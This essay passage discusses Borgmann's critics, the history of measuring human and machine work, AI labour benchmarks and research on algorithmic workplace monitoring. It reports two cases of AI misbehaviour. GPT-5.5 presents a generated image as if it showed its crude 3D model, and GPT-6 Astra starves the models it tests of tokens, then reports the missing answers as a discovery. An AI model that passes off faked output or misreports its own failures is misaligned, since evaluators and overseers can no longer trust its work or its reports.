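Feenberg's counterexample is computer networks, which Borgmann had said make people disposable to one another. Engineers built the early networks to distribute data, but users turned them into a way of talking to people. In 1995, Feenberg studied an online group for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that causes paralysis. About 500 patients and carers read its messages, and dozens took an active part. They discussed dying and sex frankly, which Feenberg thinks may be because they knew one another only through the computer. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the disease's national society.

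In *Response to My Readers*, Borgmann (2002) praises Feenberg's account of how users adapt technology against its designers' intentions, and credits such users with making industrial democracies fairer. But he notes that Feenberg himself allows that such cases may be "few and far between". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann also holds that being a device is a matter of degree, with the hearth and the heating plant as extreme cases.

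These replies answer the charge of essentialism, but they leave a more modest theory. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for in a workplace, but not to predict how often they will find it. Feenberg's point applies to the hospital too. The nurses could use the response times to show that the night shift needs another member of staff, which would draw attention to their working conditions.

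### Can devices be engaging?

In *Devices of Engagement*, Verbeek (2002) argues that Borgmann uses "engagement" to mean both exertion, such as chopping wood, and absorption in something worth doing for its own sake, such as playing the piano. Devices often reduce exertion, but they don't directly threaten absorption, because nobody runs merely to get somewhere or cooks a feast merely to stop being hungry. Devices can even increase both. An electronic piano lets students in shared houses keep playing, and some cooks work harder once they own a microwave because they can prepare a separate portion for each person.

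Replying to Verbeek, Borgmann agrees that engaging devices exist and says he had already mentioned skiing and cycling, which depend on technology. But he asks how typical they are, and reminds Verbeek that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data.'" If a Dutch visitor complained that the United States gives too little foreign aid, Borgmann could truthfully reply that three of his friends write large cheques to Oxfam, but the complaint would still stand.

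That is a fair reply, but it applies to the hearth and the wheelwright's shop as well. Borgmann says the American evidence on information technology is "not encouraging", but the evidence in his endnote is more mixed. He cites one study that linked internet use to social isolation, notes that critics attacked its methods, and cites later work by the same researcher that found the opposite.

Verbeek's distinction helps us judge what a nurse loses when the hospital cares only about her output. A machine that fetches the linen spares her some exertion she probably won't miss, but if she no longer has time to sit with a frightened patient, she loses part of what made the job worth doing. Software that wrote up her notes might give her that time back, provided the hospital didn't use the time to assign her more patients.

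### Nostalgia

Many critics think Borgmann idealizes the past. Premodern families kept a fire going to stay warm, and much of the work was drudgery. The household he describes around the stove also divides chores by sex and age. Myron Tuman doubted that anyone could reconcile progressive politics with such a conservative picture of the family.

Borgmann answers that a family is any two or more people "who have cast their lot together", including two women or two men, and that the law should protect such families. He still wants them to eat together. He also concedes that shared traditions don't make people good, noting that the great church at Freiburg, where he was born, did nothing to prevent antisemitism. His definition deals with Tuman's worry about who counts as a family, but it doesn't settle who in the family has to do work such as chopping wood.

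Even Borgmann's favourite modern examples are open to dispute. The philosopher Hans Achterhuis, a devoted runner, says in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn* that running is solitary and fits perfectly into technological culture. Other critics point out that some people have neither the time nor the money for focal practices. A nurse who works double shifts, for example, may have little time to cook and be glad of a frozen dinner.

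The narrower claim about work is less open to the charge of nostalgia. A historian can describe what Sturt's men knew about timber without wishing that anyone still had to saw it by hand. But a fair comparison has to include what the old ways of working did badly. Farmers presumably welcomed more reliable wheels, and before the hospital began timing its nurses, some patients may have rung for half an hour without anybody noticing.

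## How did people and machines come to be measured on one scale?

The rival view to Grover's benchmark inversion is that measures such as speed and cost were first applied to people. On this view, managers first split human work into small, uniform steps and set a time and a price for each, and engineers later built machines to carry out the steps. If this is right, an employer who judges a clerk by speed or cost per task is using measures that did not come from AI.

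### Dividing mental labour

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the revolutionary government. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory, and he organised the calculation the same way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a slightly larger group worked out starting values. Between 60 and 80 others, some reportedly out-of-work hairdressers, did the rest by adding and subtracting.

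A table of square numbers can be worked out by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each of these gaps is 2 more than the last. Someone who has never learned to multiply can continue the table by adding 2 to 9, which makes 11, and then 11 to 25, which makes 36. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but over a short stretch of the table, a formula whose values can be worked out by addition comes close enough.

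The English mathematician Charles Babbage realised that a machine could do these additions. *AI at Work* (Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini, 2024) describes his Difference Engine, a calculator he designed in the 1820s, as an attempt to build de Prony's organisation of the work into a mechanism. Babbage also noticed that dividing a job lets an owner buy only as much of each kind of labour as the job needs. Suppose a table takes ten hours to produce, and only one of them requires a mathematician. If a mathematician does all the work at £5 an hour, the table costs £50. If an assistant does the other nine hours at £1 an hour, it costs £14. To plan this saving, the owner has to find out how long each step takes.

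Matteo Pasquinelli, the philosopher who wrote this part of the paper, concludes that once the division of labour has gone far enough, techniques for measuring labour suggest designs for new machines. He calls this a metric theory of automation and applies it to AI as well. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the Perceptron in the 1950s, was a psychologist by training. Pasquinelli says Rosenblatt took the Perceptron's mathematics from psychometrics, the field that produced IQ tests. On this view, machine learning automates a statistical method that psychologists first used to rank people.

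Pasquinelli's argument is strongest for calculation, where each addition in Babbage's machine matches one that a person used to do. It is weaker for translation, because nobody divided that work into steps and then built a language model to take them over. Pasquinelli himself says that AI can model many kinds of work and does not imitate one particular division of labour. Shared mathematics does not show a shared purpose either, since an engineer can use a psychologist's statistics to sort handwriting without ranking anybody.

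### Stopwatches and human computers

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing manual work with a stopwatch in the 1880s. An observer split a job into basic movements, timed a good worker on each, dropped the movements that seemed wasteful and added up the remaining times, with an allowance for rest and delay. The total became the standard time for the job, and pay often depended on meeting it. In Taylor's most famous story, which historians have since shown he embellished, labourers at Bethlehem Steel went from loading about 12 tons of pig iron a day to 47.

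Taylor's standard time resembles a human baseline in that both are based on the performance of selected people under selected conditions, but are presented as what a task requires. Taylor's standard, though, came from a strong labourer and was applied to other labourers.

Before electronic machines arrived, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Observatories and armies employed them, and many were women. In the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to employ people who had lost their jobs in the Depression, some workers did only addition. Engineers described the speed of the new machines by comparing them with these workers. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out the path of an artillery shell, and ENIAC, a computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, took 30 seconds. In *When Computers Were Human* (2005),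 David Alan Grier describes a wartime scientist who used a unit called the "kilogirl", which apparently meant a thousand hours of calculating by women.

In her essay *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994), the historian Lorraine Daston argues that eighteenth-century thinkers had regarded calculation as a mark of intelligence, and that it lost this prestige as it passed to low-paid workers and to machines. Much of the decline came before any calculating machine was good enough for the job. In de Prony's workshop, people with little mathematical training had already produced accurate tables, which made calculation look like drudgery. Babbage's plans to mechanise it strengthened that impression.

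Daston's history is the best precedent for the fear that people will think less of whatever AI can do. But it shows an activity, calculation, losing prestige, which could happen without anyone scoring a person against a machine. It is also unclear how much of the loss was due to machines, because low-paid workers had taken over the calculations first.

### Tests made for machines

Some measures used on AI have little to do with managing workers. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces benchmarks back to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each laboratory tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test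 other teams' methods. One team had reported 78.4% accuracy, but its method got 19.6% of the Bell Labs characters right.

Other laboratories asked Highleyman for the cards, and he posted them to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his data, but researchers used the data as a standard anyway. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA made shared tests official policy. In the 2000s Netflix offered a million dollars for the best system for recommending films.

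These researchers wanted to compare machines with one another, so they did not need a person's score. They did rely on people for the right answers, because the correct label for each character was whatever its writer had intended. Teachers had for generations marked pupils by the share of questions they got right. Still, Orr and Kang present the shared dataset as a solution to an engineering problem, and nothing in their history suggests that Highleyman took the idea from a school or an office.

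### From exams to lists of jobs

As AI systems became able to attempt almost any written question, developers began giving them existing tests for people, such as school exams. More recently, they have turned to lists of what people do at work. The most important is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides hundreds of occupations into tasks. It replaced a dictionary of job titles that American employment offices had used since the 1930s to match people with vacancies.

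Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had AI models attempt more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 ratings of the results from experienced workers. They found that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of work, with few sudden jumps on particular tasks. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. This is sensible for their purpose, but a benchmark made this way covers only the parts of a job that a model can try, whereas an employment office used such a list to describe the whole job.

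In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) put jobs and AI systems on the same set of scales. They chose 18 abilities, including working memory, and graded how much benchmark questions demand of each, from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how much each ability mattered in their work. The scales therefore describe AI systems partly by how common each level of ability is among people.

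### What commensuration does

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens named the general process commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into one common number. It turns differences of kind into differences of amount, which makes comparison much easier but also makes it easy to forget what the number leaves out. People sometimes refuse to take part. The Yavapai, a Native American people in Arizona, objected when officials planning a dam tried to put a price on their ancestral land, because they did not see the land as something that could have a price.

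Most commensuration is less dramatic, as when a customer sensibly compares two quotes for a new roof. For tests that compare people and AI, the main things to find out are which differences the common number leaves out and who or what represents "human" on the scale. Both vary more from test to test than you would expect from the headlines.

### Twelve accountants

Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 accountants to attempt four month-end scenarios. Each required them to search a company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

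Mercor calls the accountants "junior", but all of them were licensed and they had about five and a half years' experience on average. Their low scores were due in large part to the tasks, which were simplified versions of ones that accounting experts had written to defeat AI models. The experts had included realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so a single missed figure could ruin a score. The experts expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Their average of 37% therefore doesn't mean accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong.

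Barton also compares costs. Each scoring criterion the accountants met cost $10.35, based on the median American accountant's wage, and each one Claude met cost $0.21, a ratio of 49 to one. Because this calculation divides cost by the number of criteria met, an accountant's mistakes count against her twice, in her score and in her cost.

Mercor gains commercially when developers take benchmarks seriously and need harder ones, and Barton says some tasks now take teams of experts tens of hours to build. The company therefore has a reason to publicise a striking result, though no obvious reason to make accountants look bad. Barton also acknowledges that the tasks tested what AI does best and left out work such as talking to clients. Four scenarios are enough to show a very large gap on tasks of this kind, but not to measure how good anyone is as an accountant.

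### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on work that people have already done. The benchmark has 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in areas such as architecture, animation and audio production. Each project includes the brief, the files the freelancer worked with and the finished product. Three evaluators compare an AI system's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the person's.

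Mazeika and colleagues also report Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. They fix the human rating at 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a system rated 600 should lose to the human work ten times for every time it wins.

This rating of 1,000 represents the combined work of many specialists in 23 categories, whereas a chess rating belongs to one player. Hardly anybody could both design an engagement ring and arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a list of instruments. The benchmark also includes only products that successfully completed the job, so another freelancer who attempted the same brief might score below the "human" level.

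The best system had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% by the summer of 2026. In November, the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) quoted a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, from a comparison published by the model's developer, Anthropic.

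People still judge the AI's work as well as provide the standard for it. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on GPT-5.5's work, it gave a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to produce a handsome picture that was supposed to show the model. A judge could discover this only by opening the model, and AI judges are still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

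### Automation and autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues have a separate measure, "autoflation", for how much AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects. For each project, they take the price of the human work or the cost of the cheapest AI system that completed it, whichever is lower. If no system completed the project, they use the human price. Then:

autoflation = 1 − (total of these lowest costs ÷ total cost by hand)

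Suppose two projects cost $100 and $300 by hand, and AI completes only the first, for $10. The automation rate is one out of two, or 50%. The lowest costs are $10 and $300, a total of $310, compared with $400 by hand. Autoflation is therefore 1 − 310/400, or 22.5%.

The automation rate does not depend on the projects' dollar value. If AI had completed the $300 project instead, again for $10, the automation rate would still be 50%, but autoflation would rise to 72.5%.

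Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the buyer had known not to try AI on the project it couldn't complete. A real buyer might pay $10 for an attempt at each project, $20 to have each result checked, and then $300 for a person to do the one that AI failed. She would spend $360 and save only 10%. Failures can cost much more than this. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project, and half the projects in the index had cost $200 or less when people did them.

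Neither figure counts useful work that AI did on a project it didn't finish. Both also leave out jobs such as managing a team and tutoring, which involves dealing with a client, because the index excludes them. A system could complete every project in the index and still be worse than people at those jobs.

### Preferences, hours and office standards

For its benchmark GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the top score in February 2026 as 74%. Experts preferred that model's output on 60% of tasks and declared a tie on 14%, so the score doesn't mean that the model could do 74% of the work.

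GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, but the instructions and files contain nearly everything the professional needs. Brand and Burnham point out that office workers usually have to find out what somebody wants, and often get feedback halfway through. They expect that even if AI models scored very high, people would spend more of their time delegating and checking, and whole professions would still be far from automated.

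The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, counted in the time those tasks take people. Its researchers test a model on tasks, mostly in software, that they have already timed skilled people doing. They then fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take people ten hours, though it may spend only a few minutes on each. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

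The time horizon resembles the kilogirl in that both measure a machine by the hours of human work it can do. The time horizon also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds reasonably well for coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that it doesn't hold for the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could do some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional.

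In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on office work from the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the output against the standards Epoch expects of its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a manager would reject or send back any employee's work with that score. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a newer round, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

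Mercor's study set "human level" at 37%, based on what 12 people scored under difficult conditions, while Epoch sets it at 100%, based on what a manager would accept from someone with colleagues, context and time to revise. A model that scored 65% on both would look far better than a professional on Mercor's scale and unfit for the job on Epoch's. Anyone who wants to use such a score to judge a person needs to know which human standard it refers to.

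### One way, or a loop?

Some of these measures began with people and others with machines. Hours of calculation, standard times, exams, chess ratings and lists of job tasks all applied to people first. Shared datasets came from engineers who wanted to compare machines, and tokens came from language models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of both models as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The nearest human equivalent to this pricing is probably the translator's fee per word.

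A measure of human work can also be changed to test AI and then applied to people again. Mercor's study is a small example. Experts made ordinary accounting tasks harder in order to catch out AI models, and accountants then sat a simplified version and scored 37%. Their score depended partly on what the experts had thought would confuse a machine. Prunty and colleagues suggest that a selection of their graded benchmark questions could serve as a test for human workers. Pasquinelli expects something similar on a larger scale, and says that AI imposes "standards of mechanical intelligence" on people as well as automating their work.

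A loop therefore fits the evidence better than a one-way transfer in either direction, but most of the evidence concerns transfer from people to machines. The evidence for transfer back to people consists of one study with 12 participants, a proposal and a philosopher's claim. Mercor wanted to learn about AI, and Barton doesn't report any consequences for the accountants who did badly. To complete the loop, an employer would have to use a score or speed from AI testing to decide whom to hire, pay or dismiss.

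The rival account is right about where most of these measures came from, but their origin does not by itself justify using them to hold people to a machine's pace. Taylor's labourers had to keep up with a strong man. A firm that now sets its accountants' targets by what Claude can do in ten minutes cannot defend the practice by pointing out that managers were already using stopwatches in the 1880s.

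## What does constant measurement of speed and output do to workers?

Taylor's observers had to stand beside a worker with a stopwatch, so they could time only a few people at once. Software lets employers time workers constantly at low cost. A barcode scanner, for example, times everyone who uses it for the whole shift. Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about how constant timing affects workers' stress, output and safety.

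### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's US warehouses are among the best-documented examples, largely because of *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report from the US Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's majority staff, working under Senator Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and read internal company documents. Amazon disputes many of the staff's conclusions, but its letters to the committee confirm much of how the system works.

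When a worker scans an item, the software records who scanned it and when. A worker's rate is the number of items divided by the hours worked, so someone who packs 2,160 boxes in nine hours has a rate of 240 an hour. The software also tracks the seconds between scans, which Amazon calls takt time, a term from manufacturing. Long gaps count as idle time unless the worker has an accepted reason for them.

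Managers compare this rate with an expected one. Some workers said they had to pick up to 450 items an hour from robotic shelves, or seal up to 600 small packages, which is one every six seconds. Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It told the committee that it bases expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for things like the season.

The software then ranks people. One manager messaged a packer that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and stood 8th out of 63. Every week, Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may get a warning. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020, warnings went only to people in the slowest group who worked at less than half the expected rate, but the committee couldn't establish whether Amazon still applies this condition.

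If warnings go to the slowest five workers in a team of 100, five people will always get one, even if everyone has just sped up by 20%. But if a warning also requires a rate below half of what managers expect, a team whose members work at similar speeds may get none. Amazon says it asks only for what the vast majority of a team already manage. That is a reasonable way to avoid impossible targets, but if people hurry because they fear coming last, their faster pace may later raise what managers expect of them.

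Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon says very few workers lose their jobs this way. The rewards for speed are modest. Some warehouses have run contests for snack vouchers or extra unpaid time off, and many offer optional games in which workers advance faster by working faster. According to the Senate HELP Committee, workers who reach a high rate get no bonus and no better chance of promotion.

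Idle time can also lead to a warning, though managers have some discretion. One worker had 48 idle minutes one morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

The pressure a target creates depends partly on the period over which the software averages a worker's speed. Another worker had to average 13 seconds between scans across his whole shift. If he spent ten minutes away from his station, he could make up the time by scanning each item about a quarter of a second faster for the rest of a nine-hour day. If his manager wanted the same average every hour, he would have to average under 11 seconds between scans for the rest of that hour.

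### How common are these systems?

The OECD survey mentioned earlier covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one software tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses covered. Tools for rewarding good work were more common than tools for punishing poor work, with 23% of all managers reporting them.

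This survey counts a firm as an adopter even if its only tool is a program that draws up shifts, or if the tool affects only some of its staff. Surveys of workers give lower figures. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on phone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries. Digital systems monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and automatically set the schedules of 24%. A companion to the study, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), adds that software assigned tasks to 21% of workers across the EU and to 40% in Poland. Other kinds of algorithmic management, such as software that sets the pace of work, were much less common.

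Another European survey, in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, found that a computer program determined working times for only 10% of respondents, less than half the Joint Research Centre's figure. Respondents had to say whether this happened "to a large or some extent", so those whose managers often overrule the software may have answered no. In the same survey, 17% said a program monitored their performance. Software therefore directs or monitors a substantial minority of European workers, but there is little reason to think that most of them work under a system like Amazon's.

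### Stress and output

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 63 studies. It reports each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. It also compares monitoring systems that gave workers feedback with those that didn't.

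| Outcome | All studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

On average, monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed. Across all the studies, monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people, as measured by the squared correlation. With feedback, the share rises to about 7%.

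The performance result is worse for employers, who usually justify monitoring as a way to maintain or raise output. The overall correlation plausibly lies between −0.06 and 0.03, so a large average benefit is unlikely. The small positive correlation with feedback is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more misconduct, such as wasting an employer's resources, perhaps because some employees saw it as a sign of distrust and retaliated.

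*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) also found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress. Two teams reviewing the same field will have drawn on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Those studies also have weaknesses. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. None of them could lose a job over it, which may be why laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while studies of real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. But most workplace studies didn't assign monitoring at random, and many took place in call centres. Staff in a closely monitored call centre may also have rude customers and short breaks, which could cause the stress.

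Targets seem to make monitoring more unpleasant. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had targets, compared with −0.08 where they didn't, but the first figure comes from only two samples, with 120 people in total. Targets made no clear difference to stress.

The large European survey suggests that the type of system matters more than whether software is used at all. About 7% of workers had employers who tracked their physical location and also used software to direct their work, mostly in sectors such as mining and transport. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues link this combination to more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, mostly office staff, had software that monitored their computer activity and evaluated them automatically, and their working conditions were not significantly worse. This weakens the case that scoring people is harmful in itself,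 though office workers may have had more control over their work to begin with. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026), a later analysis of the same survey, links algorithmic management to more intense work and finds that the harms tend to add up when workers face several practices at once. It also finds large differences between countries.

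The employer's purpose may matter too. In research published by the US think tank Equitable Growth (2024), monitoring used to support workers, such as by protecting their safety or helping them improve, was not linked to worse health. Monitoring used to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up had a much stronger link to poor health and well-being. Employers who use software to punish people may also treat them badly in other ways, so the finding doesn't show that changing the purpose would remove the harm. In their meta-analysis, Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring meant to help workers develop to measure its effect on stress or satisfaction.

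### Where monitoring helps

An average close to zero can include cases where monitoring works well. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in those that had it with changes in those that didn't yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior rather than because they were replaced. Waiters who sold more could also earn more in tips.

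This is better causal evidence than most of the studies of stress provide, and it appears to conflict with the finding that monitoring is associated with more misconduct. But the software looked for one kind of dishonesty, so honest waiters had little to fear from it, whereas a system that ranks everyone by speed can threaten people who have done nothing wrong.

*The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies, found that call-centre agents did better work when they were assessed more often. The studies compared different frequencies of assessment, so they don't show what would happen if employers stopped assessing agents altogether. If supervisors checked struggling agents more often, the results might understate the benefit. But the studies measured the agents' work by call-quality scores, which agents can learn to raise without being more helpful to callers.

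Siegel and colleagues also mention an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific limit to meet. A captain's fuel use is close to what the airline wants to reduce, while a packer's hourly count of box scans is further from what a warehouse might want of her, which includes packing the right item and going home without an injury.

### Truck drivers and the clock

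In 2017, the US government began requiring long-haul truck drivers to use electronic devices that log their hours. The law already limited their driving hours, but drivers could easily falsify paper logs. Officials hoped the devices would reduce accidents caused by tiredness. According to the University of Arkansas, the Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

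The devices made drivers obey the limits on their hours much more often. But *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that crashes did not fall immediately, and that they increased among small firms. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported a 9% increase for firms with two to 20 trucks. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving also rose.

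This is probably because drivers are often paid by the mile. Suppose a driver plans to cover 600 miles in ten hours, but a delay at a warehouse leaves her only nine. With a paper log, she might have driven for ten hours and written down nine. With an electronic log, she has to average about 67 miles an hour instead of 60 to earn the same money. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for stricter enforcement against one offence leading people to commit another.

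Many large firms had installed the devices before the law required them. Busier roads or bad weather alone should have raised citations for unsafe driving about as much at these firms as at others, but citations rose more at small and medium-sized firms that had not used the devices before. They rose at large firms too, so something else may have contributed. The results cover the period soon after the change, and drivers and their customers may have adapted since.

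The log recorded drivers' hours rather than their output, and on its own it should have slowed them down. The trouble came from combining it with pay by the mile, which rewards throughput. A regulator who wanted the log's benefits might have done better to look at how drivers were paid, or how long warehouses kept them waiting.

The log, which was meant to protect drivers, also made it easier to monitor them in other ways. Levy argues in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that employers and other companies added their own surveillance to the government's.

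### Does Amazon's pace injure people?

The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. Amazon is large enough to raise that average, so the gap is wider when the company is excluded. In each of the previous seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other warehouses. Amazon compares itself only with warehouse employers that have more than 1,000 staff, because its own buildings in this comparison average 1,400. Neither comparison can show whether speed is the cause, because warehouses also differ in layout, stock and how carefully they record injuries.

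Amazon's own research provides better evidence. In 2020, the company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why injuries had fallen by 40% early in the pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and tested 42 possible factors. It found that injuries rose with the number of items people processed per hour. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for being slow.

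Amazon had stopped issuing warnings for slow work in March 2020 and let people take unlimited unpaid leave until May. The team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries, and asked the company to keep the pause and try more flexible time off. Senior leaders refused and asked for proposals that would cut injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". When the warnings returned in October, they covered the slowest 3%, as the team had suggested, but Amazon later raised the share back to 5%.

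Project Soteria's findings are suggestive but weaker than the committee implies. Much else changed in early 2020, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one policy. Managers also issued more warnings for attendance and behaviour while they couldn't issue them for slowness. And a worker who is already in pain may slow down, get a warning and then report an injury that the warning didn't cause.

In 2022, Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Project Soteria's work. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at little more than half the rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury, and called this "frailty".

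That finding is compatible with speed causing injuries. Suppose an experienced picker handles 250 items an hour and has a 2% chance of injury over some period, while a beginner handles 100 and has a 4% chance. If both have to work faster and their risks rise by a quarter, to 2.5% and 5%, the faster worker is still safer, but the job has become more dangerous for both. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the same people as their pace changed. Core AI couldn't do that with its data, and it acknowledged that some people might have slowed down because they were already hurt. It also didn't know what rate managers had expected of each worker.

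Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. It calls Project Soteria flawed and points out that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. But it also says that it delivers fast by keeping products closer to customers, not by pushing people harder. If so, faster deliveries don't mean that people packed faster, and the fall in injuries is little evidence of what happens when they do.

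Amazon's stronger point is that a judge dismissed Washington state's citations accusing it of putting workers at risk. After six weeks of testimony, the judge found that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling doesn't prove that the pace was safe, but the judge heard from experts on both sides, while the committee relied heavily on workers who came forward and on the 285 documents Amazon chose to provide.

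In 2021, an Amazon team called Project Elderwand estimated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* gives the limit as 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift. If each item takes one movement and the worker has an hour of breaks, that is about 216 items an hour, well below the rates that many pickers described. Amazon says it tested forced breaks and found that they didn't work, but the Senate committee objects that the company never adopted the limit itself.

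The other project was a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse, in which pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different task. Injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. Picking slowed at first, from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was faster than at the start. This suggests that Amazon may not always have to choose between speed and safety, but a three-month trial at one site is weak evidence, and the committee couldn't establish whether the company adopted this version of rotation permanently.

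### Applying the three tests

Most of these systems pass the use test because warehouse workers can lose their jobs over their rates and drivers face penalties over their logs. The surveys are less conclusive because much of what they count is only monitoring.

The displacement test gives more varied results. The restaurant owners wanted less theft and got it, so they had no need to give up an old aim. In trucking, drivers shifted from one offence to another, but there is no sign that regulators stopped caring about crashes. The regulators had predicted how many crashes the devices would prevent, and researchers could use crash records to see that the policy was falling short.

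Amazon's refusal to keep its pandemic policies is the best evidence that speed displaced safety, because leaders had to choose between the two and chose speed. They did so in 2020, two years before Core AI gave them reasons to doubt the research. But Amazon disciplined people for slow work before the pandemic too, so safety may never have outranked speed there. Amazon also made some safety changes at its own expense, such as redesigning workstations so that people could work in safer postures.

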